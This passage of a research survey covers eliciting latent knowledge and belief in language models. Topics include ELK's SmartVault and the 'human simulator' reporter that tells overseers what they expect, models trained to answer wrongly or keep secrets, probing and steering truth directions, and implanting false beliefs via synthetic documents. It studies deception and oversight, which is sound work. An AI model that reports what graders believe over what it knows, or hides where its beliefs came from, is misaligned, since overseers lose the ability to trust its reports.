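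Qiu and colleagues also connect these methods with reflective equilibrium, John Rawls's name for the state people reach by adjusting their principles and their judgements about cases until the two agree. Some philosophers object that beliefs which support each other are circular, and this can matter for ICM. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to two statements both being true and 0.1 to both being false. Each label can be predicted perfectly from the other whether both are "true" or both are "false", so ICM's predictability score is the same for the two labellings. Qiu and colleagues define coherence as the probability of all the labels together, which here is the probability of the first label multiplied by that of the second given the first. This gives 0.9 when both labels are "true" and 0.1 when both are "false", so the model's prior probabilities for the statements break the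 tie.

C. I. Lewis made a related point in 1946 about witnesses who tell the same story. Suppose two witnesses answer a yes-or-no question independently, each is right 60% of the time, and yes and no are equally likely beforehand. If they agree, the probability that they are right rises to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69%. If each is right only half the time, their agreement gives no evidence that they are right. If the second witness just repeats the first, the probability stays at 60%. A model's answers are more like those of witnesses who have read the same newspapers, because they may agree either because they are right or because the texts the model learned from share the same mistake.

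## Eliciting latent knowledge: what a model must know to predict well

Coherence alone doesn't show which of several accounts a model relies on. Another approach is to start from something the model does well and work out what it must know to do it. If its predictions could not succeed without a fact, then by this definition the model knows the fact, regardless of what it outputs. This inference can overestimate what a model knows. Someone who reliably predicts lunar eclipses must know something about them, but perhaps only the cycle in which they recur, and not that the earth's shadow causes them.

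*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asked how to train a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but its outputs don't show. This problem is now usually called ELK.

### The diamond in the vault

The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an imaginary building, the SmartVault, which protects a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI operates it. The central part of the AI is a predictor, which takes a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI searches for a sequence whose predicted video people would judge good, then carries it out.

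Some sequences of actions lead to a video that looks good without protecting the diamond. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows the room with the diamond still in it. The predictor correctly predicts that the camera will show a diamond. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the tampering, because otherwise it couldn't have predicted what the camera would show once the screen blocked its view of the room.

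The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Researchers would train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope that it also answers correctly when people can't tell.

This training could produce two kinds of reporter. A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the situation into human terms, while a human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video.

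Christiano and colleagues make the difference precise by supposing that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, networks of variables linked by conditional probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. A person might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator searches the predictor's points for the diamond and converts its coordinates into one of the person's values. The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video from the predictor, then reasons from them as the person would.

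When the robber uses the screen, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is still there. But in training they give the same answers, because people can tell what happened in every training situation. Both reporters get the same loss, so the data doesn't favor either one. If people sometimes label a situation wrongly, the human simulator fits the data better, because it copies their mistakes.

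### What the two reporters would answer

Christiano and colleagues also give a numerical example in which a robber will steal the diamond unless the vault stops the theft. The vault's actions have a feature X that looks harmless, such as reading one location in the computer's memory over and over. This can corrupt nearby locations and help to disable the camera. Given X, the predictor puts the probability of tampering at 49% and the probability of a successful defence at 1%. People can see X but don't understand why it matters, so they put both at 1%.

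The diamond looks safe if either event happens. If they are independent, the predictor's probability that it will look safe is 0.49 + 0.01 − 0.49 × 0.01, or about 50%. By the same calculation, people expect it to look safe only about 2% of the time.

The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities. The human simulator starts from the predicted video. Half the time, the video shows that the diamond is gone, and a person would conclude that there was neither tampering nor a successful defence. The other half of the time, the video shows the diamond, and a person would give tampering and a successful defence about 50% each, because they seemed equally likely beforehand. Averaged over all cases, the human simulator gives 25% for tampering and 25% for a successful defence.

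| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Successful defence | 1% | 25% |
| Both | 0.5% | 0.25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.5% | 6% |

(Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% for "both" in the human simulator's case. That seems to be the figure for the cases where the diamond looks safe, which are only half of the total.)

The human simulator makes the diamond seem 25 times as safe as the predictor's own probabilities imply. In its answers, tampering and successful defence also coincide much less often than they would by chance. This is because a person who has found one explanation for the video no longer needs the other, and the human simulator copies this reasoning. Researchers could look for such patterns without knowing the right answer in any particular case. However, Christiano and colleagues also describe a more elaborate reporter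 that starts from the person's conclusions and adjusts its answers to hide the pattern.

### Ruling out the human simulator

Christiano and colleagues test each training method they propose by trying to imagine a case in which it would produce a bad reporter. They reject the method if they find even one such case, because they want a method that would still work for AI systems much more capable than people.

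One proposal is to penalize complicated reporters, because a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only rules for converting the predictor's representations into human concepts. But those rules get more complicated as the predictor's representation of the world gets further from ours. If the predictor represents the room as a very large number of interacting fields, the rule for finding a person in it might be more complicated than a model of how people reason.

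Another proposal is to penalize reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the finished video, whereas the direct translator can use what the predictor worked out earlier. The penalty fails if the robber disables the camera first and decides later whether to steal. Once the camera is disabled, people will believe the diamond is safe whatever the robber decides, but whether it is safe still depends on that decision. The penalty then favors answering according to what people will believe, because the reporter can work that out from an earlier step.

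The Alignment Research Center, which published the problem, then offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, mostly for ideas that avoided the counterexamples known at the time but ran into new ones.

Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state. If the diamond is safe in one world and stolen in another, but the video is the same, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both. But a reporter could vary its answers without making them informative, by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that a person would find compatible with the video.

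Sam Marks proposed penalizing sudden changes in the answers. The robber might put up the screen in one second, then on another attempt in half a second, and so on, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The diamond disappears every time, but the human simulator abruptly changes its answer when the screen goes up too fast to see. This proposal assumes that small changes in the predictor's state correspond to small changes in the world. If the predictor stores its picture of the world as sentences, inserting the word "not" is a small change to its state that can greatly change what it represents.

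Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a general version of the difficulty. They replace the human simulator with an "evaluation simulator", which reports whatever the people or programs grading its answers would take to be true. They prove two main results about agents that perform as well as possible:

- If the graders make mistakes in training, and the mistakes follow a pattern that the agent can learn, every such agent is an evaluation simulator.
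- If the graders make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, then training that has no preference among equally capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator.

For example, an engineer might label a thousand simple programs correctly but miss subtle bugs in harder ones. The labels on the simple programs fit an agent that predicts whether a program works just as well as one that predicts what the engineer would say.

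The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. It shows only that an evaluation simulator is possible, and it assumes that training doesn't favor any agent over others that perform equally well. Real training methods do favor some, such as simpler ones, and the penalties that Christiano and colleagues considered were attempts to make training favor the right ones. The theorem rules out a guarantee based only on the model's behavior, which leaves open methods that also examine how the model arrives at its answers.

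Friedl and colleagues also define an honest answer as the one the agent considers most probable, given what it observes and its own model of the world. A football referee who wrongly suspects the linesmen of taking bribes, and therefore overrules a correct report, makes an honest call that is false. In this version of the problem, researchers are therefore eliciting belief rather than knowledge, and even "belief" may be too strong. If a weather model gives sunshine a probability of 40%, rain 35% and fog 25%, its honest answer is "sunshine", even though it gives a 60% probability to other weather. Friedl and colleagues prove that honest answers are also true if the agent is capable enough and its observations determine the answer.

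### What counts as knowing

Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of knowledge. Their appendix "What does 'knowledge' mean?" lists seven features that, when found together in a case, strongly suggest that a model gave one answer while knowing that another was better. For example, suppose the reporter answers no to "Has anyone tampered with the camera?" even though the robber has put up the screen.

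1. **The question is clearly about something in the world**, in this case and in the training examples. Here it is about whether something stops the camera from showing the room.
2. **The two answers are very different.** "Yes" and "no" are, but two close estimates of a temperature might not be.
3. **The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand.** People know that a screen changes what a camera records.
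4. **The model understands how people use the relevant words.** It can predict what people would say about tampering, even in hypothetical cases. It would also answer correctly where people can, if doing so lowered its loss.
5. **The fact matters to the model's task.** Which predicted video is best depends on whether the screen is there.
6. **Some feature of the model's computation is reliably correlated with the fact, and the model gets a lower loss because of that correlation.** For example, one of its activations might be high whenever something blocks the camera, and this might make its predicted videos more accurate.
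7. **In this particular case, the model does much better than it would have done if its answer had been right, and does so because of the same feature.** It predicted that the camera would show a diamond. Without the screen, the camera would have shown an empty pedestal, and the prediction would have been badly wrong.

The sixth feature is the central one, and it requires more than a successful probe. Suppose thefts happen mostly at night, and one of the predictor's activations is high at night. A probe could use this activation to guess whether there will be a theft, and would be right more often than chance. But the activation improves the predicted videos because it indicates how dark the picture will be, not because it is correlated with theft. So by this criterion, it isn't evidence that the model knows about the theft.

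The list also requires the answer that the model supposedly knows to be correct. The reliable correlation excludes many lucky guesses, much as Nozick's account does by requiring a belief to track the truth.

The criteria work better for knowledge of tampering than for knowledge of whether the diamond is still there. Once the screen is up, the video will be the same whether or not the robber takes the diamond, so a predictor can get the video right without working out what happens to the diamond. The same prediction would also have been right if the vault had stopped the robber at the door. Its success is therefore not evidence that the predictor knows the diamond is gone, even if it does know. This may not matter much to the owner. Christiano and colleagues point out that the owner could simply learn that the video doesn't show what is really happening, and reject any plan that leads to this.

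Christiano and colleagues offer the list as evidence of knowledge, not as a set of necessary conditions. They also allow that a case could have all seven features even though, intuitively, the model doesn't know. People would have to judge such cases one at a time, and they don't expect a formal definition until someone has solved the problem. They consider this acceptable because every method they examined fails in cases where the model obviously knows better. This reasoning is good enough for showing that methods fail, but showing that a method succeeds, or that no method can, would also require deciding what the model knows in the unclear cases.

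### How hard the information may be to extract

A formal definition of a model's knowledge would have to specify how much can be inferred from the model's state. The broadest definition would count everything that follows from the state. But then a predictor that represents how a set of dominoes is arranged would also know exactly how they will fall, even if it never works that out.

A narrower proposal, called L-knowledge, counts only what a short and fast program could extract. The program reads a record of the predictor's computation and gives two outputs. The first says whether the program can tell, in this case, if some fact holds. If it can, the second gives the answer, which must be correct. The model has L-knowledge of the fact in this case if the program can tell and

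K + log T < L,

where K is the length of the program, T is the time it takes to run, and L is a limit that we choose. With logarithms to base 2, a program of 1,000 bits that takes about a million steps has a total of 1,000 + 20 = 1,020. The model has L-knowledge of what this program extracts if L is 1,100, but this program doesn't establish it if L is 1,000.

The first output prevents a trivial solution. In any single case, either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" gives the right answer, so if being right in one case were enough, every model would know everything. But a program can still contain a description of one case, print the right answer when it recognizes that case, and otherwise report that it can't tell. Such a program has to be long enough to recognize the case, so a low L excludes it, but with a high enough L any fact about the case counts as known.

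In another respect, the definition is too strict. A program has to read a fact without error, so one that is right 95% of the time doesn't count. Most of the probes described earlier would not show any L-knowledge. Allowing a certain error rate would fix this, but the rate would be another number to choose.

The definition also gives too little weight to running time. It is meant to exclude information that is present but unusable, like the contents of an encrypted book. Suppose the predictor's state contains a fact encrypted with a 128-bit key. A program that tries every key would need up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about ten billion billion years at a trillion attempts per second. Yet this running time adds only about 128 to K + log T. A program with the key written into it would also be only 128 bits longer, and would finish almost at once. Unless L lies in a narrow range, the definition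 treats the encrypted fact the same way as a readable one.

A still narrower option is to require the model to know that it knows. Suppose someone believes that water consists of tiny demons, but their predictions about water all agree with chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could give the chemist's answers, so in one sense the knowledge is there, but the person is unaware of it. Deliberate deception seems to require such awareness, because a deceiver has to know what the truthful answer would be. The right way to read a model's state might also be easier to find if the model has this awareness. L-knowledge limits how long the right program takes to run, but not how long it takes to find. Nobody seems to have formally defined this narrower kind of knowledge.

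The criteria of Christiano and colleagues suggest, roughly, that a model knows a fact when it behaves differently because of the fact and thereby gets a lower loss. This excludes information that the model contains but doesn't use, which L-knowledge would include. It doesn't require the model to know that it knows, since a model's behavior can depend on an estimate it can't report. An unproven conjecture would connect the two approaches. It holds that if a model's plans depend on a fact, a fairly short and fast program can extract that fact. A search for L-knowledge would then find everything the model uses in its plans, along with some things it doesn't use.

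### Finding the right dictionary

A reporter can also go wrong by matching words to the wrong parts of the predictor's state. The training answers determine which sentences should be true, but not what the word "diamond" refers to in that state. The reporter could match "diamond" to whatever the predictor uses to represent eggs and still give the correct answers in training, as long as it reinterprets the other words to fit.

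More training data helps against only some of these misreadings. Suppose the predictor's state contains a million yes-or-no features that vary independently at random. About 1,000 of them will match any given set of 10 training answers by chance, while probably none will match a set of 40. But a reporter can also combine features, and there are so many more combinations than features that some may still match all 40 by chance.

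A flexible enough reporter could even work out what answer a person would give and then construct an interpretation of the predictor's state that makes that answer true. By Gödel's completeness theorem, any consistent set of sentences in first-order logic is true under some interpretation. This reporter would mislead people just as the human simulator does, even though every answer would be true under its own interpretation. Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem for human language in 1980, arguing that the truth of a theory can't determine what its words refer to.

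Christiano and colleagues' criteria exclude many false dictionaries because they require that the feature a word stands for contribute to the model's success. The representation of eggs, for example, doesn't help the predictor show where the diamond will be. Another suggestion is to train the reporter on the work of experts who study how networks compute, and to follow each feature from when it first appears in training. Such a reporter would have to take the predictor's structure into account, though it would also learn the experts' mistakes.

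Sometimes no translation is clearly right. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who think that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and who question a model that represents viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers think the model should answer that miasma was present, because something real produces the pattern of illness that people attribute to miasma. If someone poisoned the guests instead, the model should answer that miasma was not present. The first answer is true only if "miasma" can refer to viruses, which is a question for philosophers of language. Christiano and colleagues treat it as a borderline case that a solution needn't settle.

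It may be possible to detect tampering without a dictionary. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* proposes finding an explanation for a model's behavior, then checking whether that explanation also accounts for new instances of the behavior. The predictor normally predicts a picture of a diamond because its computation represents a diamond in the room. With the screen up, it predicts the same picture for a different reason, and that difference could trigger an alarm. The plan depends on finding sufficiently specific explanations, and the post says there is no simple intuitive reason to expect that to be tractable.

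### Models that answer wrongly or keep a secret

To test methods for ELK, researchers need a model that gives wrong answers even though it has the right ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when "Bob" appeared. They made 96 of these quirky models, one for each combination of 12 sets of yes-or-no questions and eight language models with up to 12 billion parameters.

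Bob's mistakes follow simple rules. In the addition task, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he accepts "23 + 45 = 78" and rejects "23 + 45 = 68". In another task, he places a city in the northern hemisphere if it is in the eastern hemisphere.

Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. This resembles the vault, because people can label only the easy cases and can't trust the model's outputs on the rest. A probe trained on Alice's questions might learn either whether an answer is correct or what the model is about to say, since these are the same for Alice but can differ for Bob.

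To measure success, the researchers compared each probe's AUROC with a floor and a ceiling:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor, 0.53 on average, came from probes trained on Bob's answers to his own questions. The ceiling, 0.87, came from probes trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, reached 0.79 and so recovered about 75% of the gap. When the test questions were not restricted to harder ones, it recovered 89%. CCS recovered 54% on the hard questions. The results of the best method varied from task to task:

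| Question | Bob's rule for answering yes | Gap recovered on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Is the city in the northern hemisphere? | It is in the eastern hemisphere. | 92% |
| Is the review positive? | It contains a word from a list of positive words. | 92% |
| Is the sum correct? | Its first digit is one too high. | 81% |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | The answer appears in the accompanying text. | 40% |

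On two other tasks, about capitals and authors, the floor and ceiling were too close together for the measure to mean much.

Probes of the middle layers usually followed the truth, while probes of later layers sometimes followed what the model was going to say. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer whose probe did nearly as well on Alice's easy questions as the best layer's probe. This rule needs no labels for Bob's questions, so researchers could apply it where the truth is unknown.

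They also built an alarm that learned what the probes' outputs normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual patterns. With the best probes, it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. The alarm seems to have responded at least partly to the difference in the model's behavior, and not just to the different name in the prompt, because it was less accurate on the tasks where the model behaved much the same for both names.

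The experiment shows that a model's activations can keep track of the right answer while the model gives a wrong one. Whether this counts as knowledge by the criteria of Christiano and colleagues depends on the task. The model has to work out the correct sum to apply Bob's rule for addition, so its success depends on the truth, but it needs only the longitude to apply his rule for cities. The probe still recovered most of the gap on the cities task, but there it was detecting information the model didn't need for its answer.

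The experiment also leaves out the human simulator. Mallen and colleagues tested whether a probe follows the truth or the model's output, but the vault's owner needs to know whether a reporter follows the truth or what people would believe. To tell these two apart, the experiment would need hard questions that the people labelling the data predictably get wrong.

More recent work trains the model itself to do the reporting. *Split Personality Training* (2026) proposes training a second persona inside the model, which can draw directly on the model's internal states, instead of training a separate component to decode them. But people still have to judge the persona's answers in training, so, like other reporters, it could learn to give the answers they expect.

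In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a task that requires hidden information. The model plays a version of the game Taboo, in which it describes a secret word without saying it. The word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to work it out from the hints it learns to give. If the word were "moon", the model might say that it lights up the night. The model could hardly keep giving good hints without something in its computation that corresponds to the moon.

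Cywiński and colleagues tried to uncover the word from the model's outputs alone and also from its activations. Both approaches were effective, in what they describe as a proof of concept. One of their tools for reading activations, the logit lens, converts the activations at a middle layer into output probabilities as if they came from the last layer. Another, the sparse autoencoder, breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

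The Taboo model meets the use requirement better than the quirky models do, but its secret is an unusual kind of fact. The secret word is "moon" only because the researchers trained the model on hints about the moon, and nothing outside the model could later make that false. In contrast, the diamond can disappear regardless of what the predictor computes.

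## When a readable signal counts as the model's own belief

The predictor in the vault example has to use what it represents about the screen, or its videos would be wrong. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model uses what the probe reads. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an uncle whose stock predictions are reliably the opposite of what happens. Someone paid for accurate forecasts can do very well by reversing everything he says. Those forecasts rest entirely on his advice, but he doesn't believe them. He buys stocks based on his own predictions, and loses money.

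A probe is like the forecaster because it is trained only to match the labels. If a signal in the activations were systematically wrong about some topic, the probe would learn to reverse it and score well.

### Information, use and error

To explain what goes wrong in the uncle case, Levinstein and Herrmann turn to Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, who proposed three conditions that a pattern of activations must meet to represent some property of a text, such as whether a noun is plural:

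1. **Information.** The pattern carries information about the property.
2. **Use.** The model uses that information to perform its task.
3. **Misrepresentation.** The pattern could, in principle, get the property wrong.

Probes test for information. Suppose half of a set of statements are true. A signal that matches the truth 90% of the time carries about 0.53 bits of information about whether a statement is true, out of a possible 1. A signal that matches it only 10% of the time carries the same amount, because reversing it makes it right 90% of the time. By this measure, the uncle's usually wrong advice is as informative as a good forecaster's. But the reversed forecasts fail the use condition, because nothing the uncle does depends on them.

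Researchers test whether a model uses a pattern in its activations by changing the pattern and watching the output. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives an example from grammar. After the word "People", a model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is". If researchers edit the activations so that "People" looks singular, and "is" then becomes more probable, the model was using the pattern to track whether the subject is singular or plural.

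The third condition is more controversial. Fred Dretske's notion of carrying information is factive, so smoke carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that if representing something always required carrying information in this sense, misrepresentation would be impossible. Statistical information, such as the 0.53 bits above, leaves room for error. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that criteria for representation don't need to include misrepresentation, because it explains nothing on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the condition redundant for truth, because any signal that marks statements as true or false could mark one wrongly.

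### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for judging whether an internal signal counts as a belief. A signal can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to call it a belief.

*Accuracy* requires the signal to be right about most statements we would expect the model to have true beliefs about, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. Similarly, someone interpreting an unknown language starts by assuming that the speakers are right about whether it is raining, but makes no such assumption about monetary policy. To test accuracy, researchers need statements whose truth is settled.

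*Coherence* requires the signal to be consistent with logic and meaning. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same value, and it should work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which claims are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent signal can't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

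*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the signal work on every subject. If a direction indicated truth for statements about cities and falsehood for statements about numbers, researchers wouldn't know how to read it on a new subject. This standard mainly benefits researchers. A model might track truth in a piecemeal way that they can't easily read, and Herrmann and Levinstein allow that it would then have beliefs in some sense, though not a unified representation of truth.

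*Use* requires the model to rely on the signal, as one relies on a belief, when it generates text. For example, a model asked to recommend an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to someone going out in the rain should choose the umbrella. If researchers push its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it then recommends the newspaper, that is evidence of use. However, what a model writes also depends on its aims. More true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one achieve their aims, but the two would write very different things.

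We can apply all four standards to a probe from Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier experiments. It reads layer 56 of LLaMA 30b and was trained on every topic except scientific facts.

| Standard | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Scientific facts | 82.1% correct |
| Coherence | Negated scientific facts | 37.3% correct |
| Uniformity | The same kind of probe, with a different topic left out of training | 72.8% correct (animals) to 97.3% (capitals) |
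| Use | Shift the activations and see whether the model's answers change | no such test in the experiment |

The probe does reasonably well on accuracy. Its results on new topics suggest some uniformity, although the figure for capitals is inflated because the training data included many of the same facts under "cities". It clearly fails on coherence. If the negated facts correspond to the statements in the first row, the probe was right about a statement and wrong about its negation in at least 82.1 − 37.3 = 44.8% of cases, so it labelled both true or both false. The experiment did not test use, so even a coherent probe could be like the uncle's forecaster.

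### Pushing the activations

Most evidence on whether a model uses a signal comes from steering, which means adding a direction to the model's activations while it writes. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues showed that steering along a truth direction can make a model's answers more truthful, and Marks and Tegmark used similar shifts to change a model's verdicts on whether statements were true. These results suggest that the models use something along those directions. But a belief about umbrellas, for example, should also affect what a model recommends when nobody asks it to judge a statement, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that nobody had a comprehensive test for such effects.

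Early work often found a direction by training a probe and then steered with the same direction. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether one direction can do both jobs well. They constructed a continuous family of directions

w(λ) = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ,

where Δ is the difference of means between true and false statements, Σ describes how activations vary among statements with the same truth value, and I is the identity matrix. When the number λ is small, the direction cancels variation that has nothing to do with truth. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means.

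In the earlier example with four statements, truth shifted the first entry, x, by 2, and topic shifted x and y together. Here Δ = (2, 0), and w(λ) is proportional to (4 + λ, −4). With λ close to 0, w(λ) points nearly along (1, −1), the direction that classified all four statements correctly. With λ = 100, it points along (104, −4), which is almost the direction of the difference of means and misclassifies two of the statements. Pushing the activations along (1, −1) changes y as much as x, even though truth doesn't affect y.

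Sadeghi and Becker tested LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on truthfulness and review sentiment. They compared directions at strengths that changed the models' predictions on unrelated text by the same amount, so that no direction could steer better simply by disturbing the model more. The best directions for probing had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The best directions for steering always lay closer to the difference of means, which was a much worse probe, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.89. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the models' preference for true answers only 21–64% as far as the difference of means did. The same separation between probing and steering appeared in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

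A model may therefore still use what a probe reads, even if steering along the probe's direction works poorly. This might partly explain why Ying and colleagues saw so little effect when they shifted activations along their general truth direction. The use condition also needs to be stated more carefully, because the direction the model uses and the direction that best reads the signal can be closely related but different.

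A change in the output isn't enough to show that the model uses the signal either, since almost any strong intervention changes something. Sadeghi and Becker also steered models towards "unknown", using the difference between questions the models couldn't answer correctly and questions they could. On wrong answers that the models gave inconsistently, the share of "I don't know" responses rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points in the three models. A random direction with the same side effects raised it by only 7, 9 and 1 points, so the direction clearly mattered. The same steering also corrected 11%, 3% and 3% of another group of wrong answers, but the random direction corrected about as many (6%, 6% and 9%). Without that comparison, one might have concluded that steering had released hidden knowledge.

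### Likely answers instead of true ones

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* that probes and steering vectors meant to capture correctness instead track how likely the model is to give an answer. They call the set of texts that express the same answer an "answer basin". "Volvo" and "Volvo makes it" would belong to the same basin. A basin's mass is the total probability of its texts, so it isn't reduced just because that probability is split among many phrasings.

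To separate correctness from likelihood, Yu and colleagues trained two kinds of probe on pairs of answers, always labelling the correct one as correct. They trained one kind on pairs where the model strongly favored the correct answer and the other on pairs where it strongly favored the wrong one. They tested both on the same new questions, using four models and three datasets, and compared them with a baseline that ranked answers by the average log-probability of their tokens. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the probes trained on pairs where the model was right beat the baseline, and the others did worse than it.

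The probes trained on the model's mistakes behaved as if they had learned to reject whatever answer the model favored, and they applied the same rule to questions the model usually gets right. It is hard to see why this would happen if they had found a signal for correctness that was independent of what the model favored.

Yu and colleagues also trained probes only on pairs of wrong answers, to pick the one the model ranked as more likely. In Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe chose the right answer to 78.0% of new science questions, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. Similarly, steering with a fixed vector, calculated by subtracting wrong answers from correct ones, favored whichever answer the model already preferred, right or wrong.

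Yu and colleagues conclude that these directions don't represent concepts such as correctness. The directions could still be relevant to belief, because beliefs can be false. A signal that follows the answers a model favors, even when they are wrong, resembles a belief more than a signal that is always correct would. However, a model that gave answers it didn't believe would presumably still assign them high probability, so a probe that followed answer probabilities would be of little use for finding out what that model believes.

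The hypothesis doesn't fit every result, either. Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked "Volvo Buses" above "BMW", even though Gemma was far more likely to say "BMW". It also ranked some other correct answers first, though the models almost never gave them. Likelihood may account for most but not all of what such probes read.

### Implanting a belief

Researchers can also study belief by trying to give a model a new one and seeing what changes. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B believe 24 false claims, such as that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods. The simplest put the claim in a persuasive system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Another edited the model's weights, one short factual claim at a time. The most elaborate, synthetic document finetuning, trained the model on 40,000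 generated articles, textbook passages and other documents written as if the claim were true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts.

They measured the depth of a belief in three ways:

- **Generality:** whether the model relies on the claim in tasks that don't mention it, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- **Robustness:** whether it keeps to the claim when told to scrutinize its beliefs, or when another model argues against it over four turns of conversation.
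- **Internal representation:** whether its activations for the claim resemble those for things it learned in the ordinary way.

Editing the weights performed poorly throughout. Both prompting and training on documents led models to rely on the claim in indirectly related tasks. When challenged, the prompted models often abandoned the claim, while the models trained on documents usually defended it and sometimes argued that their opponent should accept it. Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, rarely abandoned the claim even when Slocum and colleagues had it reason about the question for up to about 1,200 tokens.

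The plausibility of the claim mattered a great deal. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law when it solved physics problems. But it identified the law as false when asked to find the errors in a text that stated it.

The evidence from probes is harder to interpret. An ordinary truth probe classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from a prompt or from training. But the prompted models gave up the claims easily, which conflicts with the probe's result. The probe may detect what counts as true in the current context, or the models may have believed the claims for a while, as a person might believe something they had just read until someone gave them a reason not to.

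Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts it already knew, and looked for any direction that separated true from false on claims left out of the probe's training. Such a direction exposed most of the implanted falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. But a direction that separates two groups of claims doesn't show that the model disbelieves one of them. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probe may have picked up a trace of that.

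Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to treat any statement inside a special tag as true. They say a model believes something when it behaves as if it does. On simple questions about statements that weren't in the training data, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. An answer counted only if the model didn't mention the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning.

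Because the model still sometimes mentioned the tag, Sutradhar and Roger added a training stage that rewarded it for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag. This raised the scores on several tests, but they warn that it also makes those scores harder to trust, since the model could have learned to hide where it got the fact. So they also used a tool that translates activations into words to look for words such as "false" and "wrong" in the model's middle layers. These words appeared strongly when the original model read a false statement in the tag, but hardly at all when the trained models did. This is better evidence than the test scores because the reward depended only on the text the model wrote.

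Implanted beliefs can also affect choices. *Social Priors* (Kumar, Eilender and Anderson, 2026) trained copies of Qwen3-32B on documents that described the users of AI systems as either mostly helpful or mostly exploitative. Each copy's activations for the claims it was trained on lay further towards the true end of a truth direction. The copies then played a game in which they could send up to $10 to another player, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. After seeing a record of exploitative behavior, the copies trained on exploitative users sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record.

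This looks like a belief about people guiding action. In one condition, however, the models' expectations didn't explain the difference in what they sent. After ten generous exchanges with a user of an AI assistant, copies trained on helpful users and copies trained on exploitative users both expected about $15 back if they sent everything, but the first group sent $8.60 and the second sent $3.70. If distrust had worked by changing what the models expected, similar expectations should have led to similar transfers. Researchers could test whether the truth direction has any part in these choices by shifting it and seeing whether the amounts change.

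### The model and the character

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* used some of the same tests on models playing 15 characters from the past, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. For each character, it used 120 false claims that people of the period believed, such as the claim that light waves travel through an invisible substance called the aether. In one test, the model asserted such a claim and then had to respond to "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In another, it had to answer a question whose answer depended on the claim.

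The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The "shift" is how far training moved the false claims on a scale where false statements average 0 and true statements average 1.

| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training, a more thorough method | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
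| Harmful advice, which made the model misbehave more generally | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

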